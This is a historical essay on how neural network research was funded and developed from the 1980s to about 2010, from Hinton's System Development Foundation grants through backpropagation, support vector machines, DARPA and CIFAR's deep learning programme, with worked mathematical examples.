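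Hinton eventually got a permanent post among symbolic AI researchers when Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh hired him in 1982. Allen Newell, who worked there, did not believe in neural networks, but he thought a large AI centre should have one person working on them in case he was wrong. Hinton told Mitchell that he accepted 26,000 dollars a year and later discovered that this was 10,000 less than the next-lowest-paid professor earned.

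### The System Development Foundation

The System Development Foundation, in Palo Alto, California, sought out work that other funders would not support. It owed its money to the Cold War. Stanford University Libraries' *Guide to the System Development Foundation (Palo Alto, Calif.) Records, 1957-1993* (2001) traces the foundation back to RAND, a think tank that worked for the US Air Force. In 1956 RAND split off its software division as a non-profit company, the System Development Corporation, which received Air Force contracts for ten years without competing for them. When the Air Force began requiring open bidding in 1966, the company decided to become a for-profit business.

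Government officials objected that taxpayers had in effect paid to build the company. Under a 1969 compromise, the old non-profit became a foundation that owned most of the new business. The foundation agreed to pay the Treasury 4 million dollars, sell its shares and give the proceeds as grants for research in the company's old fields.

Selling the shares took eleven years. The trustees planned a public offering for 19 December 1972, but the day before, President Nixon announced that the bombing of Hanoi would resume, and the stock market fell. Offerings in 1973 and 1976 also failed. The Burroughs Corporation bought a controlling interest in December 1980. Stanford University Libraries date the foundation's active grant-making to 1980–1988, but its small staff started work only in 1981.

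Charles Smith, the director of programs, came from the US Department of Energy. He began by holding seminars for the trustees on who was already funding what, because they wanted to fill gaps. They settled on eight areas, including neuroscience, robotics, computer music and "non-Von Neumann computation", meaning computers that do not work through one instruction at a time. Neural networks fitted well under either that last area or neuroscience.

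A researcher first sent in a short proposal. If it suited the programme, Smith sent it to outside experts for confidential review, and he or a reviewer sometimes visited the laboratory. The trustees made the final decision at their quarterly meetings. At first they insisted on seeing every document, but by December 1982 they had found the documents too technical and too numerous, so they relied on the reviewers' recommendations and staff summaries.

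Quality alone was not enough, because the foundation preferred important projects that "seemed unlikely to receive money from other institutions". Smith seems to have taken this seriously, because he sometimes helped researchers rewrite a proposal for the National Science Foundation or the Pentagon. Applicants learned to argue that they were unlikely to find money elsewhere. In January 1982 the Salk Institute (1982) wrote to Smith about a five-year proposal by Francis Crick. Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, had turned to studying the brain and attended the San Diego group's meetings. The institute argued that after recent government cuts, work so close to the edge of current science had little chance of public money. That may have been true of the subject, but Crick was a Nobel laureate at a famous institute and hardly a neglected outsider.

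The trustees also decided to spend all of the foundation's money, because they thought it would have more effect over a few years than spread over a long period. By 1984 they had committed half of it and stopped encouraging new applicants, and the foundation closed on 30 June 1988. It gave RAND about $7 million to manage grants that were still running.

### The man who wanted research that wouldn't work

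The foundation is best known for a story from a 2015 article in the Chronicle of Higher Education. A reader copied part of the article into an online discussion, Slashdot's *The Believers* (2015). In the story, Smith introduces himself to Hinton with the words "You don't know me, but I know you". He says he works for the System Development Corporation and is especially interested in research that "either won't work" or won't work for a long time. Hinton received $350,000.

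The archive supports the core of this. It holds files on three linked grants to Hinton, with papers from 1982 to 1987. Other details differ:

- Smith worked for the foundation. The corporation by then belonged to Burroughs.
- The foundation's stated preference was for important work that others would not fund, which is not the same as work that will probably fail. Smith may have been joking, or Hinton may have improved the line over the years.
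- The story makes the grant sound like one man's hunch, but the usual procedure included expert reviewers and a vote by the trustees.
- Most contacts began with a recommendation from someone who already knew the foundation. Its files on Norman and Rumelhart start in 1981, a year before Hinton's, so his name may have come from San Diego.

The archive's list of files gives no sums for research grants, so the story is the only source for the $350,000 figure. It is also unclear whether the figure covers one of the three grants or all of them.

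Stanford University Libraries list files on more than a hundred projects that the foundation funded, and only about half a dozen of the grants went to people closely involved with neural networks. Besides Hinton and Crick, these recipients included Norman and Rumelhart, their San Diego colleague David Zipser, and Terrence Sejnowski, a physicist turned neuroscientist who worked with Hinton. The foundation also paid for Donald Knuth's typesetting software, Marc Raibert's hopping robots, computer music at Stanford and robotics at MIT's AI laboratory. The grant files for a Stanford centre for the study of language, whose approach was closer to logic than to neural networks, take up more than seven boxes, while Hinton's take up six folders. Paperwork is a rough guide to spending, but the grants look much more like a broad spread of bets than a prediction that neural networks would succeed.

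Smith found good people whom other agencies might have missed. That is impressive, but it isn't evidence that he could tell in 1982 which of his eight areas would transform computing, so his record doesn't prove that a funder could have picked out neural networks.

### Hopfield's network

In the year Smith's grant files on Hinton begin, neural networks gained a much larger audience in physics. John Hopfield, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, published a network that works as a memory. Each unit is either on (+1) or off (−1), and every pair of units shares one weight, which acts in both directions. To store a pattern, one raises the weight between each pair of units that agree in it and lowers the weight between each pair that disagree. Hopfield gave every state of the network an energy,

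$$E = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i \ne j} w_{ij}\,s_i s_j$$

where *s* is the state of a unit and *w* the weight between two units. The units update one at a time, and a unit switches only if this lowers the energy. The network must therefore come to rest, and if it does not hold too many patterns, it usually comes to rest at or near a stored one. Started from a damaged picture, it fills in the rest. Physicists already used the same formula for magnetic materials whose atoms pull one another in conflicting directions. They could apply methods they knew, for instance to calculate how many patterns a network can hold, and many moved into the subject. They might have come sooner. Hinton told Galanos that Willshaw's memory dated from around 1970, and that if Hopfield's network had come first, people could easily have seen Willshaw's as an advance on it.

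### Backpropagation on exclusive-or

Hopfield's network had no hidden units, so it did not help with the problem that had stopped Widrow and Rosen in the 1960s, which was how to correct a hidden unit when nobody knows what its output should be. Backpropagation calculates the correction from the error at the network's output.

It requires a change to the units. A perceptron's unit jumps from 0 to 1 when its sum reaches the threshold, so a tiny change in a weight usually has no effect at all, and the trainer cannot tell which direction is better. Backpropagation uses units that rise smoothly. If *s* is the weighted sum minus the threshold, the unit's output is

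$$\sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

This is 0.5 when *s* is 0, close to 1 when *s* is large and close to 0 when *s* is very negative. Where the output is *a*, the slope of the curve is *a*(1 − *a*).

The smallest network for exclusive-or has two inputs, one hidden unit and one output unit, with each input connected to both units. Suppose all four weights from the inputs start at 0.5 and the weight from the hidden unit to the output unit starts at −1. The thresholds start at 1 for the hidden unit and 0.5 for the output unit. The trainer turns both inputs on, so the right answer is 0.

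1. **Run the network forwards.** The hidden unit gets 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, so its output is 0.5. The output unit gets 0.5 + 0.5 from the inputs and −1 × 0.5 from the hidden unit, minus its threshold of 0.5. That is also 0, so the network answers 0.5.
2. **Measure the error.** The usual measure is half the square of the gap between the answer and the right answer, here 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.125.
3. **Find the output unit's error signal.** This is how fast the error grows as the unit's sum grows. It equals the gap times the slope of the curve, 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. It is positive, so the sum should come down.
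4. **Pass the signal back.** The hidden unit affects the error only through its connection to the output unit. Its own signal is therefore the output unit's signal, times the weight between them, times the slope of the hidden unit's curve: 0.125 × (−1) × 0.25 = −0.031. It is negative, so the hidden unit should be more active.
5. **Adjust every weight.** The slope of the error for a weight is the signal of the unit at its receiving end times the activity at its sending end. For a threshold it is the unit's signal with the sign reversed. The trainer subtracts each slope, using a step size of 1.

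| | Before | Slope | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each input to the hidden unit | 0.5 | −0.031 | 0.531 |
| Threshold of the hidden unit | 1 | 0.031 | 0.969 |
| Each input to the output unit | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Hidden unit to the output unit | −1 | 0.063 | −1.063 |
| Threshold of the output unit | 0.5 | −0.125 | 0.625 |

With the new values the network outputs 0.39 instead of 0.5, which is closer to 0. The trainer then does the same for the other three cases and starts again. Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published a run in which a network of this shape learned the problem after 558 passes through the four cases. After training, its hidden unit was active only when both inputs were off. A person solving the problem by hand would more naturally have the unit detect that both inputs are on, but either works, and nobody had specified what it should detect.

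In a network with more layers, step 4 repeats from each layer to the one before. A unit that feeds several others adds up the signals it gets back from them. One backward sweep gives the slopes for all the weights and takes about as much work as running the network forwards. The alternative is to nudge each weight in turn and rerun the network, which would take over 100,000 runs per example for the digit reader with 100,352 weights in its first layer.

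Backpropagation has no guarantee like Rosenblatt's, and in principle it can get stuck, as Minsky and Papert had warned. Hinton told Galanos that people believed this for many years without testing whether networks actually got stuck. In practice, backpropagation found "pretty good solutions" that were good enough.

### An idea that several people had

The calculation applies the chain rule from introductory calculus, and several people arrived at it independently. Seppo Linnainmaa described the general method in a 1970 master's thesis at the University of Helsinki. He wanted to trace how rounding errors build up in a long computation, and did not apply the method to neural networks. Paul Werbos developed it in his 1974 Harvard doctoral thesis on forecasting in the social sciences. He saw that it could train networks with hidden units, and published that application in the early 1980s. David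 Parker and Yann LeCun each found their own versions by the mid-1980s.

In a conversation at San Diego, according to Stanford HAI, Hinton suggested that Rumelhart treat the error as a quantity to minimise and derive a learning procedure from that, and Rumelhart then worked out how to send the error signal backwards. They published the method with Williams in Nature in 1986. Hinton readily tells interviewers that they did not invent backpropagation. He told Mitchell that their contribution was evidence that it could learn useful representations. In his example, he gave a network facts from family trees, each consisting of a person, a relationship and a second person, and trained it to supply the second person. Its hidden units came to represent features such as a person's generation, which was not explicit in the training data.

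Even Hinton underestimated backpropagation, which he then thought was "a silly idea". He was going to be an editor of the group's two volumes, but dropped out in 1985 because he preferred the Boltzmann machine, a method in which units switch on and off partly at random. He now calls that decision a mistake. A funder who asked the best-informed person in the field which method to back in 1985 would have got the wrong answer, so it was better to fund Hinton and leave him free to change his mind.

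Isolation probably delayed the spread of backpropagation by several years. The people who most needed the method in 1974 had left the field or were students with no influence, like Hinton, and they had little reason to read theses on social forecasting or rounding errors. Werbos has said he visited Minsky in the early 1970s to propose a joint paper on training networks with several layers, but Minsky was not interested. Slow computers cannot explain the whole delay, because the exclusive-or run needed only 2,232 tiny forward and backward calculations, which even Edinburgh's overcrowded machine could have managed in 1973.

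It is much less clear that an earlier start would have produced useful technology sooner. The networks Rumelhart trained in the 1980s still had very few inputs and a single hidden layer, and the computers of the time could not handle much more. Ten extra years of theory might have led to better methods, or researchers might have grown discouraged sooner.

Backpropagation existed by 1974, but the people who could use it had not heard of it. A modest grant to bring people from different fields together might have shortened the delay by putting the right people in touch, as Norman's Sloan money did a few years later when it brought Hinton to Rumelhart.

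## The boom of the late 1980s and the second decline, 1988 to 2004

Neural networks quickly became fashionable after Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published backpropagation in 1986. Olazaran cites a count by Michel Rappa and Koenraad Debackere of MIT, in which the field grew from about 200 researchers in 1986 to 1,200 in 1988. A meeting in California in 1985 had 60 participants, and one in San Diego in 1987 had at least 1,500. Bernard Widrow, who had left the field in the 1960s, went to a meeting in Utah in 1986 and heard a speaker say that Widrow had done something similar in 1963. Nobody there knew what he looked like, so he raised his hand and introduced himself.

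Much of the excitement came from demonstrations. In 1986 Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained a network called NETtalk to read English aloud. It took seven letters at a time as input and produced the sound of the middle one. After about 12 hours of training on 1,024 words, it got 95% of the sounds right, and 78% on further text from the same speaker. DECtalk, a commercial program built from rules, still did better. But NETtalk took one summer to build, while DECtalk had taken about 15 years of research, although its designer said the comparable part had taken only three.

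Businesses joined the boom. The *Los Angeles Times* article *The Day of Brain-Like Computers Is Dawning* quotes a consultant's estimate that the number of copies of neural network software in use rose from fewer than a dozen in June 1987 to almost 10,000 in July 1988. The United States had 35 to 40 start-ups in the field. One of the few finished products assessed mortgage applications.

### What DARPA proposed and what it spent

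ARPA, which had paid for most of symbolic AI and refused to fund Rosenblatt, was now called DARPA. In the summer of 1987 Jasper Lupo, a manager there, asked for position papers on neural networks and received almost 300. He then commissioned a national study. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989) reports that its panels heard some 250 presentations in five months. Widrow directed the study and many panel members were neural network researchers, so a favourable verdict was likely. But the panels also heard from Minsky, and from the physicist Richard Feynman, who asked what neural networks were good for, how anyone knew, and how well other techniques did the same job.

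Widrow warned in his overview that hype "casts a dark shadow" over the field, but Lupo told a conference in 1988 that neural networks were more important than the atom bomb. DARPA hoped to have a system with the intelligence of a bee within five years, according to *Military Funding*, a page on a Swarthmore College website.

The study led to a proposal for an eight-year programme costing $390 million. Widrow had wanted five times as much. DARPA approved $33 million for an exploratory phase, which Olazaran says was to last 28 months, though *The Nation* (Los Angeles Times, 1988) gives 17. Depending on which length is correct, this was between $14 million and $23 million a year, compared with an average of $49 million in the proposal.

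Craig Fields, DARPA's deputy director of research, openly called the programme a gamble. He said they hoped large networks would do well on large problems, even though small networks did not do well on small ones, and he acknowledged that the theory was too weak to support this hope. The Scientist's *Funding Briefs* reported that much of the money would go on comparing neural networks with a rival statistical method for speed, accuracy and cost. The comparison was a sensible way to handle an idea with enthusiastic supporters and little proof, and it followed Feynman's advice to look at the alternatives.

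The full cost is harder to establish. Alspector and Dietterich (2020), in *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning*, write that early successes led to a full programme, which ran for eight years in all, but they give no total. Eight years at the lower rate of the exploratory phase would have cost about $113 million, less than a third of the proposal. The real figure may be quite different, because cuts to the defence budget caused problems early on. Alspector and Dietterich say that neural networks showed "clear superiority" in tests on speech, sonar and target recognition. They are not neutral judges, because Alspector had served on one of the study's panels and DARPA supported the article.

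Even the exploratory phase received a substantial share of American AI funding. The US Commerce Department's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* puts federal spending on AI research at about $150 million a year from 1989 to 1994. DARPA's neural network funding was equivalent to between 9% and 16% of that. By 1989, the National Science Foundation, the Navy, the Air Force and NASA also had neural network programmes, as did the European Community and West Germany.

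### Reading digits and cheques

The best-known success of these years came from Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. The lab began working on handwritten digits in the mid-1980s, according to *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM. The US Postal Service supplied the examples because it wanted machines to read ZIP codes. Yann LeCun, who joined Bell Labs in 1988, designed the networks.

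A later version, LeNet-5, takes a picture of 32 by 32 pixels. Its first layer has six maps, each a grid of 28 by 28 units. Each unit receives input from only a five-by-five patch of pixels, and all the units in a map share the same 25 weights and one threshold. Each map therefore detects one small feature, such as a slanting edge, anywhere in the picture. The layer has only 156 adjustable numbers (6 × 26). If every unit had its own connection to every pixel, the layer would need 4.8 million weights.

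The second layer halves the width and height of each map, so the exact position of a feature matters less. Two more layers repeat the process with larger features, and the last three combine the results into ten outputs, one for each digit. This kind of network is called convolutional. Fukushima's neocognitron had a similar layout, but LeCun trained his network with backpropagation.

LeCun, Léon Bottou, Yoshua Bengio and Patrick Haffner reported the results in 1998. After training on 60,000 digits, LeNet-5 misread 0.95% of 10,000 new ones. Cheques are harder to read than single digits because the program must first find the amount and decide where one digit ends and the next begins. The Bell Labs system tried several ways of cutting up the amount, scored the pieces with the network and chose the most consistent reading. If no reading was convincing, it passed the cheque to a person. On business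 cheques with printed amounts, it read 82% correctly, got 1% wrong and passed on the other 17%. Banks considered a system worth having if it could handle half the cheques with less than 1% wrong.

NCR, a maker of bank equipment, built the system into its cheque-reading machines in 1996, and by 1998 it was reading several million cheques a day. AT&T had paid for the work because it expected to sell the result, so this success did not depend on a funder willing to support unpopular ideas.

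By 1993, according to the Commerce Department, banks were also using neural networks to detect fraud, insurers to assess applicants and factories to sort fruit. North American suppliers of neural network software earned about $26 million that year, compared with $150 million for suppliers of rule-based systems. Werbos (1994) reports in *Neural Networks for Flight Control* that postal officials told him the best ZIP code readers were neural networks. The claim is secondhand, and Werbos had an interest in the field's success because he had helped to invent backpropagation, but the Bell Labs results make it plausible.

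### Why researchers preferred support vector machines

In 1995 Corinna Cortes and Vladimir Vapnik, also at Bell Labs, published the support vector machine. Like a perceptron, it learns to separate two classes of examples with a weighted sum. The perceptron stops at the first weights that get every example right, even if the boundary passes very close to some of them. A support vector machine finds the boundary with the widest possible gap on either side. If *x* is the list of inputs for an example and *y* is its class, written as 1 or −1, the machine solves

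$$\text{minimise } \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 \quad\text{so that}\quad y_i(w\cdot x_i + b) \ge 1 \text{ for every example } i$$

Here *w* is the list of weights and *b* is the threshold with its sign reversed. The gap is 2/‖*w*‖ wide, so the smallest weights give the widest gap. The examples at the edges of the gap are the support vectors, and they alone determine the boundary. For noisy data, Cortes and Vapnik let some examples fall on the wrong side but penalized them.

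Exclusive-or still defeats a plain weighted sum of two inputs. But suppose a person adds the product of the inputs as a third input. The sum

$$x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$$

is 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise, so a threshold of 0.5 separates the cases. This is also the boundary with the widest gap. The product does the job of a hidden unit, but a person has chosen it, whereas backpropagation would have had to learn it.

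For a picture of 784 dots, one could add every product of up to four dots, which makes about 16 billion inputs. The machine never has to calculate them. Training requires only one number for each pair of examples, the sum of the products of their matching inputs, and a short formula called a kernel gives that number directly from the original dots. For products of up to four dots, a suitable kernel is

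$$K(x,z) = (1 + x\cdot z)^4$$

This had advantages over a neural network. The problem has a single best boundary, and a standard program finds it from any starting point. A neural network could end up with different weights on each run, and its designer had to choose the number of units and the step size largely by trial and error.

Support vector machines also came with a guarantee that suited small datasets. Removing an example that is not a support vector and retraining the machine leaves the boundary where it was, so the machine classifies that example correctly. If each example is left out and tested in turn, only the support vectors can cause errors. A machine trained on 1,000 examples with 50 support vectors would therefore make at most 5% errors in this test, which is a reasonable guide to its performance on new data. The argument holds even with 16 billion inputs. A neural network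 with 100,000 weights could memorise 1,000 examples, and its designer had no comparable guarantee that it had not done so.

Neural networks had little advantage in accuracy. In comparisons that LeCun and his colleagues published in 1998, a support vector machine misread 110 of 10,000 digits, while LeNet-5 misread 95. The support vector machine came this close even though nothing in its design was specific to images.

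The method had weaknesses, but they mattered less at the time. Alspector and Dietterich point out that people usually had to design its inputs carefully by hand. The number of pairs also grows with the square of the number of examples. A computer of the 1990s could handle the million pairs that a thousand examples make. A million examples make a trillion pairs, but few researchers then had a million labelled examples.

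It was therefore reasonable for researchers to choose support vector machines in 1998. These researchers were a different group from those who had dismissed Rosenblatt. By the 1990s statistical methods were spreading through AI. Judea Pearl had shown how programs could reason with probabilities, and IBM had used statistics from large collections of text to build speech recognition systems. Most machine-learning researchers now agreed with the connectionists that programs should learn from examples, but disagreed about which method was best.

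### Why deep networks were hard to train

A neural network's main advantage over a support vector machine is that it can learn its own features, and with many layers it can build complicated features from simple ones. But backpropagation worked badly in networks with many layers because the error signal tended to shrink as it passed back through them, which is now called the vanishing gradient problem. In the exclusive-or example above, the signal fell from 0.125 to 0.031 across one layer.

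In a chain with one unit per layer, *k* such steps change the signal by a factor of

$$\prod_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,a_i(1-a_i)$$

Each step multiplies the signal by a weight and by the slope of a unit's curve, *a*(1 − *a*), which is never more than ¼. If the weights are 1, ten steps make the signal at least a million times smaller. The last layers learn, but the first hardly change from their random starting weights, so the last layers have to work with nearly random features.

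Larger weights do not reliably solve the problem, because they tend to push units towards 0 or 1, where the curve is almost flat. If the units stay on the steep part, the signal can instead grow with each layer until training becomes unstable. Sepp Hochreiter, a student in Munich, analysed the problem in his 1991 diploma thesis, and Bengio and two colleagues published a similar analysis in 1994. LeCun limited the problem by using few layers and units with a steeper curve, but nobody yet had a general solution.

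Networks with many layers also seemed unnecessary. By 1989, mathematicians had proved that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, if the layer has enough units. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the number of units is practical or that training will find the right weights. Still, researchers could reasonably ask why they should struggle with ten layers when one was enough in principle. Alspector and Dietterich say that until about 2010 most neural networks had just two layers of adjustable weights.

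### What the publication counts measure

In February 2018, Cardon and colleagues searched Web of Science, a database of scholarly publications, using two lists of terms. The connectionist list included "perceptron", "deep learning" and "Boltzmann machine". The symbolic list included "expert system", "theorem prover" and "Lisp", the main programming language of symbolic AI. The researchers then compared the number of publications cited in each set of papers and plotted the ratio for 1935 to 2005. Their counts put connectionist work ahead from the mid-1990s.

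Neither list includes "support vector machine" or "Bayesian network", Pearl's main tool, so the result shows only that neural networks overtook symbolic AI, which was no longer their main rival in machine learning. Neural networks could have been losing ground to support vector machines at the same time.

The ratio could also have risen because symbolic AI declined. Communications of the ACM reports that combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from its 1986 peak and reached its lowest point around 1999. Grants for all kinds of AI became harder to get, so a neural network researcher who lost one in 1995 did not necessarily lose it because of prejudice against neural networks.

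The dating is a bigger problem. The curves begin in 1935, before any of the connectionist search terms existed, so they must use the date of the cited work. A 1998 paper cited mostly after 2012 still raises the connectionist score for 1998. Some of the lead in the 1990s may therefore come from later citations.

Evidence from the time also shows that the field was active, though much of the work was outside computer science. In a 1990 survey of 700 neural network researchers, which Olazaran cites, 34% had come from electrical engineering, 19% from the physical sciences and only 18% from computer science. Success in those other fields did not help Hinton get a paper into a machine-learning conference.

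### The evidence for exile

Hinton, LeCun and Bengio have often told interviewers that reviewers dismissed their work in these years. Conferences kept their reviews confidential and funders seldom publish refusals, so most of these accounts rest only on memory. A single rejection would prove little anyway, since leading conferences reject most submissions.

Better evidence comes from a 2003 paper by Patrice Simard, Dave Steinkraus and John Platt of Microsoft. They wrote that in 2000 the organisers of Neural Information Processing Systems, a conference founded in 1987 for work on neural networks, had pointed out that submissions with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted, while those on support vector machines were more likely to be. Weaker researchers may have been slower to change topic, so the pattern doesn't prove that reviewers were unfair. But it is contemporary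 evidence that neural networks had gone out of fashion even at a conference named after them. Simard and his colleagues also reported an error rate of 0.4% on the same kind of digits with a convolutional network, the best result published until then.

A funder around 2000 had more evidence than one in 1975. Neural networks were reading millions of cheques a day and held records on a standard test. But nobody had shown that they would do equally well on harder tasks, such as recognising a dog in a photograph, and the small difference between 95 and 110 mistakes on that test was poor evidence that they would.

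The researchers who now describe these years as exile had jobs at the time. Hinton was a professor in Toronto and Bengio in Montreal, and LeCun worked in industrial laboratories before moving to New York University in 2003. Their lack of students, prestige and large grants was a handicap, but their position was far more secure than Hinton's had been in 1973.

### How much of the period was neglect

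"Decades of neglect" best describes the period from about 1970 to the early 1980s, and even then it applies only to AI, since psychologists, engineers and mathematicians kept working on neural networks. It is wrong for 1986 to the mid-1990s, when governments on three continents ran neural network programmes, conferences were crowded and the technology had paying customers. From then until 2004, machine-learning researchers increasingly preferred other methods, for good reasons, while engineers and banks kept using neural networks.

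Researchers did much less work on networks with many layers. These were harder to train than shallow ones, and there was no proof that they were worth the trouble. General funding for neural networks, such as DARPA's, could easily go to shallow networks and special chips instead. By 2004, a funder who wanted to protect this neglected work would have had to support the few people still interested in it.

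## The Canadian programme that backed deep learning, 2004 to 2014

In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) agreed to support some of the few people still interested in networks with many layers. CIFAR is a non-profit, funded mostly with public money, that brings together researchers from different universities to work on large questions. Hinton directed the new programme, called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, for its first ten years.

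Hinton already knew the institute well. He told Do (2025), in *Reach 2025*, that he moved to Toronto in 1987 partly because CIFAR offered him a fellowship. He held the fellowship until 1998, when he left to set up a neuroscience unit in London, and returned to Toronto in 2001.

### How CIFAR chose it

Hinton's *Curriculum Vitae* (2015) lists a CIFAR workshop on the future of machine learning in July 2002, a $10,000 grant in 2003 to develop a proposal, and a workshop on neural computation in Vancouver that December. *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024) names Bengio and David Fleet among the colleagues who made the proposal with Hinton. Their stated aims, which did not include a product or a test score, were to find out how the brain learns and interprets what it sees, and to build machines that learn in similar ways.

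Mel Silverman, a physician whose job was to recommend new programmes to CIFAR, met about 15 of the researchers at a Vancouver hotel, probably during the December workshop. He noticed that the others fell silent when Hinton spoke, and he liked the scale of the problem and the researchers' willingness to risk their reputations on it. Silverman was not an expert on machine learning, so he judged the people more than the method, and an expert might well have turned them down.

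His recommendation was only one step, at least under the rules described in ISED (2017), the Canadian innovation ministry's evaluation of the institute. A council of senior academics advises CIFAR's president on each programme, and the board makes the decision. A programme runs for at least five years, and CIFAR renews it only after a review by outside researchers whom CIFAR selects. CIFAR's *Learning in Machines & Brains*, which uses the programme's present name, dates the first two renewals to 2008 and 2014. The first came well before the ImageNet result, so reviewers must have seen some promise in the work. But CIFAR's peer reviewers were rarely harsh. Between 2011 and 2016, they rated 78% to 89% of its researchers "outstanding" or "excellent".

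A funder in 2004 also had better evidence than Silverman's impressions. Hinton had been a Fellow of the Royal Society since 1998, so CIFAR was backing an eminent scientist with an unfashionable idea, which is less risky than backing an unknown one. And in 2004 LeCun and two colleagues published a test on photographs of toys, in which a support vector machine misclassified about 13% of the new objects and a convolutional network about 7%. Hinton (2006) cited this test as evidence that a single layer of features was not enough to recognise solid objects, and called support vector machines the "current version of denial". It was one experiment on plain toys, and CIFAR's reviewers may not have known about it. Still, the two methods had been almost level on handwritten digits, and a funder could have looked for a gap like this one that widened on a harder task.

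### Five million dollars or ten

A press account from 2015 puts CIFAR's support at about $10 million over ten years. Hinton lists half that: $2.5 million for five years from 2004, and another $2.5 million for a five-year renewal in 2009. Since he directed the programme, his figures are probably the better guide to what it had to spend. The larger figure may include CIFAR's staff and overheads. A later evaluation by ISED gives CIFAR's core budget as about $21 million a year. Divided equally among the 14 programmes that CIFAR ran in 2017, that would be $1.5 million each, so $1 million a year is a believable full cost for one of them. (According to Hinton's list, the System Development Foundation's first grant to him was $462,011, not the $350,000 of the popular story.)

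CIFAR's grant of $500,000 a year had to support the whole network, and split among the 15 or so people at the Vancouver hotel, it would have come to about $33,000 each before meeting costs. CIFAR does not pay salaries. Its members keep their university posts, and ISED describes what they receive as "a relatively small amount".

Much of CIFAR's support consisted of bringing researchers together. Between 2004 and April 2012, Hinton organised or helped to organise 17 CIFAR workshops. Some were on learning methods and others on the brain, including one on inhibitory interneurons, which reduce the activity of other brain cells. Many took place in Vancouver in December, when the Neural Information Processing Systems conference met there, so members already had a reason to be in town. From 2005, the programme also ran an annual summer school lasting about a week. Sandusky reports that the first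 had 28 students, who had competed for their places. LeCun, Andrew Ng and Max Welling were among the programme's early members.

Other funders paid for much of the research. In 2004 Hinton's own laboratory received $121,000 a year from Canada's science research council, $200,000 a year for a research chair, and about $122,000 a year for computing equipment. The total, about $443,000 a year, was nearly as much as CIFAR was giving the entire network. The Gatsby Foundation, a British charity, had committed £10 million (more than 20 million Canadian dollars at the time) over ten years to the unit that Hinton founded in London. Although the London unit studied much besides neural networks, CIFAR had substantial company in backing them, contrary to the common claim that it was almost alone.

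### Training one layer at a time

University of Toronto Magazine dates the modern era of neural networks to two papers that Hinton published in 2006. In the first, Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh described a way around the vanishing gradient problem, which had left the early layers of a deep network with nearly random weights. They trained each layer by itself before training the whole network.

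They built the network from restricted Boltzmann machines, a simpler form of the method that Hinton had preferred to backpropagation in 1985. Such a machine has a layer of visible units, one for each dot in the picture, and a layer of hidden units. Every visible unit connects to every hidden unit, and each weight works in both directions, as in Hopfield's network. Units in the same layer do not connect to each other. A hidden unit *j* switches on at random, with probability

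$$p(h_j = 1) = \sigma\Big(b_j + \sum_i v_i w_{ij}\Big)$$

Here *v* is 1 if a dot is on and 0 if it is off, *b* sets how easily the unit switches on, and *σ* is the smooth curve used in backpropagation.

The machine learns without labels. The program shows it a digit, and some hidden units switch on. The program then runs the connections backwards, so that the hidden units produce a picture of their own, and feeds that picture in to set the hidden units again. Each weight changes by

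$$\Delta w_{ij} = \varepsilon\big(\langle v_i h_j\rangle_{\text{real}} - \langle v_i h_j\rangle_{\text{own}}\big)$$

where *ε* is a small step size. The brackets stand for how often dot *i* and unit *j* are on together, first with real digits and then with the machine's own pictures. Suppose they are on together for 60% of the real digits but only 45% of the machine's pictures. With a step size of 0.1, the weight between them rises by 0.015. The machine's pictures gradually come to resemble real digits, because the hidden units have picked up regularities such as strokes.

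Hinton and his colleagues stacked three of these machines:

1. They trained the first, with 500 hidden units, on 60,000 images of digits.
2. They fixed its weights, ran every image through it and treated the activity of the 500 hidden units as a new set of pictures.
3. They trained a second machine, also with 500 hidden units, on those new pictures.
4. They trained a third, with 2,000 hidden units, on the activity of the second together with ten extra units that gave the right answer. The program used the labels here for the first time.
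5. They adjusted all the weights together, because each layer had learned without any information about what the later ones would need.

The result was a deep belief network with about 1.7 million weights. It misclassified 2.49% of 10,000 new digits after the fourth step and 1.25% after the fifth.

In the second paper, Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov used backpropagation for the final adjustment and got 1.2%. Bengio and three colleagues in Montreal then tested whether training the layers separately was really what helped. Their results are in the lower half of this table:

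| Method | Digits misread | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Deep belief network | 1.25% | Hinton, Osindero and Teh |
| Support vector machine | 1.4% | Hinton, Osindero and Teh |
| Best ordinary network | 1.51% | Hinton, Osindero and Teh |
| Deep network, layers trained separately first | 1.2% | Bengio and colleagues |
| Network with one hidden layer | 1.9% | Bengio and colleagues |
| Deep network, backpropagation only | 2.4% | Bengio and colleagues |

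The lead over the support vector machine was only 15 digits in 10,000, which could be chance. Convolutional networks had also done better years earlier, with 0.95% for LeNet-5 and 0.4% for Microsoft's network. But their designers had built in the fact that neighbouring dots belong together, and the methods in the table had no such help. They would have done just as well if someone had scrambled the dots of every picture in the same way. (The support vector machine that made only 110 mistakes in LeCun's comparison had help too, because a program had straightened its digits first.)

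Bengio's comparison was more informative. With backpropagation alone, the deep network did worse than the one with a single hidden layer, as sceptics would have expected. Training its layers separately before backpropagation halved its errors. By 2006, two years into the programme, researchers had some evidence that general-purpose deep networks were worth the effort, which they had lacked in 2004.

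### A first method that did not last

Deep belief networks were useful for about six years. Hinton's students began applying them to speech in 2009. ISED reports that Microsoft, Google and IBM found deep networks significantly more accurate than the statistical models that had dominated speech recognition for 30 years. By 2012, Android phones were using deep networks.

By then simpler methods, some of them developed by members of the programme, were replacing the separate training of layers. In 2010 Xavier Glorot and Bengio analysed how large the starting weights should be. The sum of a unit's *n* inputs typically grows with the square root of *n*, so starting weights of around 1/√*n* keep signals at a steady size from layer to layer. In the same year Vinod Nair and Hinton promoted units that pass on a positive sum unchanged and otherwise pass on zero. The slope of such a unit is 1 when it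 is active, so the error signal no longer had to shrink at every layer.

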